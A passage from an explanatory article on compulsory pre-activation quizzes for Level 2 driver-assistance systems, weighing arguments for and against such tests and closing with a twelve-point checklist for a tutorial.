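| US motor vehicle administrators' guidelines | Nothing | No, they are recommendations to states |

### Should a test be compulsory?

Gu argues that a test should be compulsory because customers have to spend some time understanding the technology before they can make the right decisions. Few drivers read the manual or take voluntary courses, which supports his argument. If the system stays locked until the driver passes, everyone who wants to switch it on has to take the test, including overconfident drivers.

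Stumpf supports even Tesla's simple quiz, because drivers learn from it straight away that they are accountable for what the car does. Jalopnik's writer calls it "Not exactly an SAT, but it's a start" and would make drivers acknowledge their liability every time they activate the system. But people who have to dismiss the same message twice a day soon stop reading it. Showing drivers a different road scene each month would probably teach them more.

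Jalopnik's joke also raises the most obvious objection, that a quiz can be too easy to show that a driver is ready. Such a quiz may even do harm, since drivers could easily take a pass as proof that they are ready, adding to the overconfidence that many owners already have. No experiment has tested this.

Another objection is that tests place the burden on the wrong party. ETSC hasn't made this argument about quizzes, but its criticism of the UN rules implies it. Frank Mütze, its automation specialist, points out that drivers remain fully responsible for everything the car does, yet must supervise it for long periods and step in within a split second. People are bad at this, and answering a question about responsibility doesn't make them better.

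The driver of a Level 2 car is already legally responsible, with or without a quiz. But a quiz gives the carmaker a record that the driver accepted this responsibility, which could help the company after a crash that few people would have avoided. A fair test would at least give the driver practice in return at the task they are accepting responsibility for.

The strongest objection to training is that it can distract from design. Nasser, who trusts design more than training, would presumably agree. ETSC wants an EU agency to investigate crashes involving these systems. It also wants an end to names such as "Full Self-Driving" for cars that need a driver. Both would help people who never took a lesson or forgot the one they took.

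The tests are still worth keeping. An on-screen tutorial costs very little per driver, and a carmaker can improve the monitoring and the tutorial at the same time. But a regulator might accept the tutorial as a substitute for fixing the car. It can avoid this by first judging the car as if its drivers had forgotten the tutorial, and then judging the tutorial by what it teaches.

### A checklist for a pre-activation tutorial

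This checklist is for a Level 2 car. Nobody has tested it as a whole, but most of the points come from the experiments on recognition, trust and memory. Tesla's two reported questions partly meet the first point and none of the others.

1. **Can the driver tell whether the system is on?** The tutorial should show the display changing during a drive as well as in a still picture.
2. **Does the driver have to judge a road?** At least some questions should show a scene and ask whether to take over.
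3. **Does the car stay silent in some scenes?** The best source is the manufacturer's own list of boundaries that the car can't detect.
4. **Can the car handle about half of the scenes?** Otherwise a driver can pass by always choosing to take over.
5. **Is there a time limit?** A correct answer after the car has left its lane should count as wrong.
6. **Does a wrong answer lead to an explanation and then a new scene?** Repeating the same question tests only whether the driver remembers the answer.
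7. **Is the pass mark high enough to defeat guessing?** Eight out of ten is reasonable for yes-or-no questions, with a limit on the number of attempts in one day.
8. **Does everyone who drives the car have to take it?** A pass by the first owner shouldn't unlock the system for a teenager, a friend or the next owner.
9. **Does it come back when the software changes?** An update that moves a limit needs at least one new scene, and the new function should stay locked until the driver has seen it.
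10. **Can a driver who fails still use the car?** The lock should apply only to the automated functions, so that nobody feels forced to click through the lesson to get home.
11. **Has the carmaker tested it at the wheel?** It should be able to show that drivers who passed took over in time more often than drivers who had only the manual. A pass rate of 99% proves nothing, because the questions may simply be easy.
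12. **Who keeps the results, and for what purpose?** Drivers should know before they start whether the company stores their answers and could use them after a crash.
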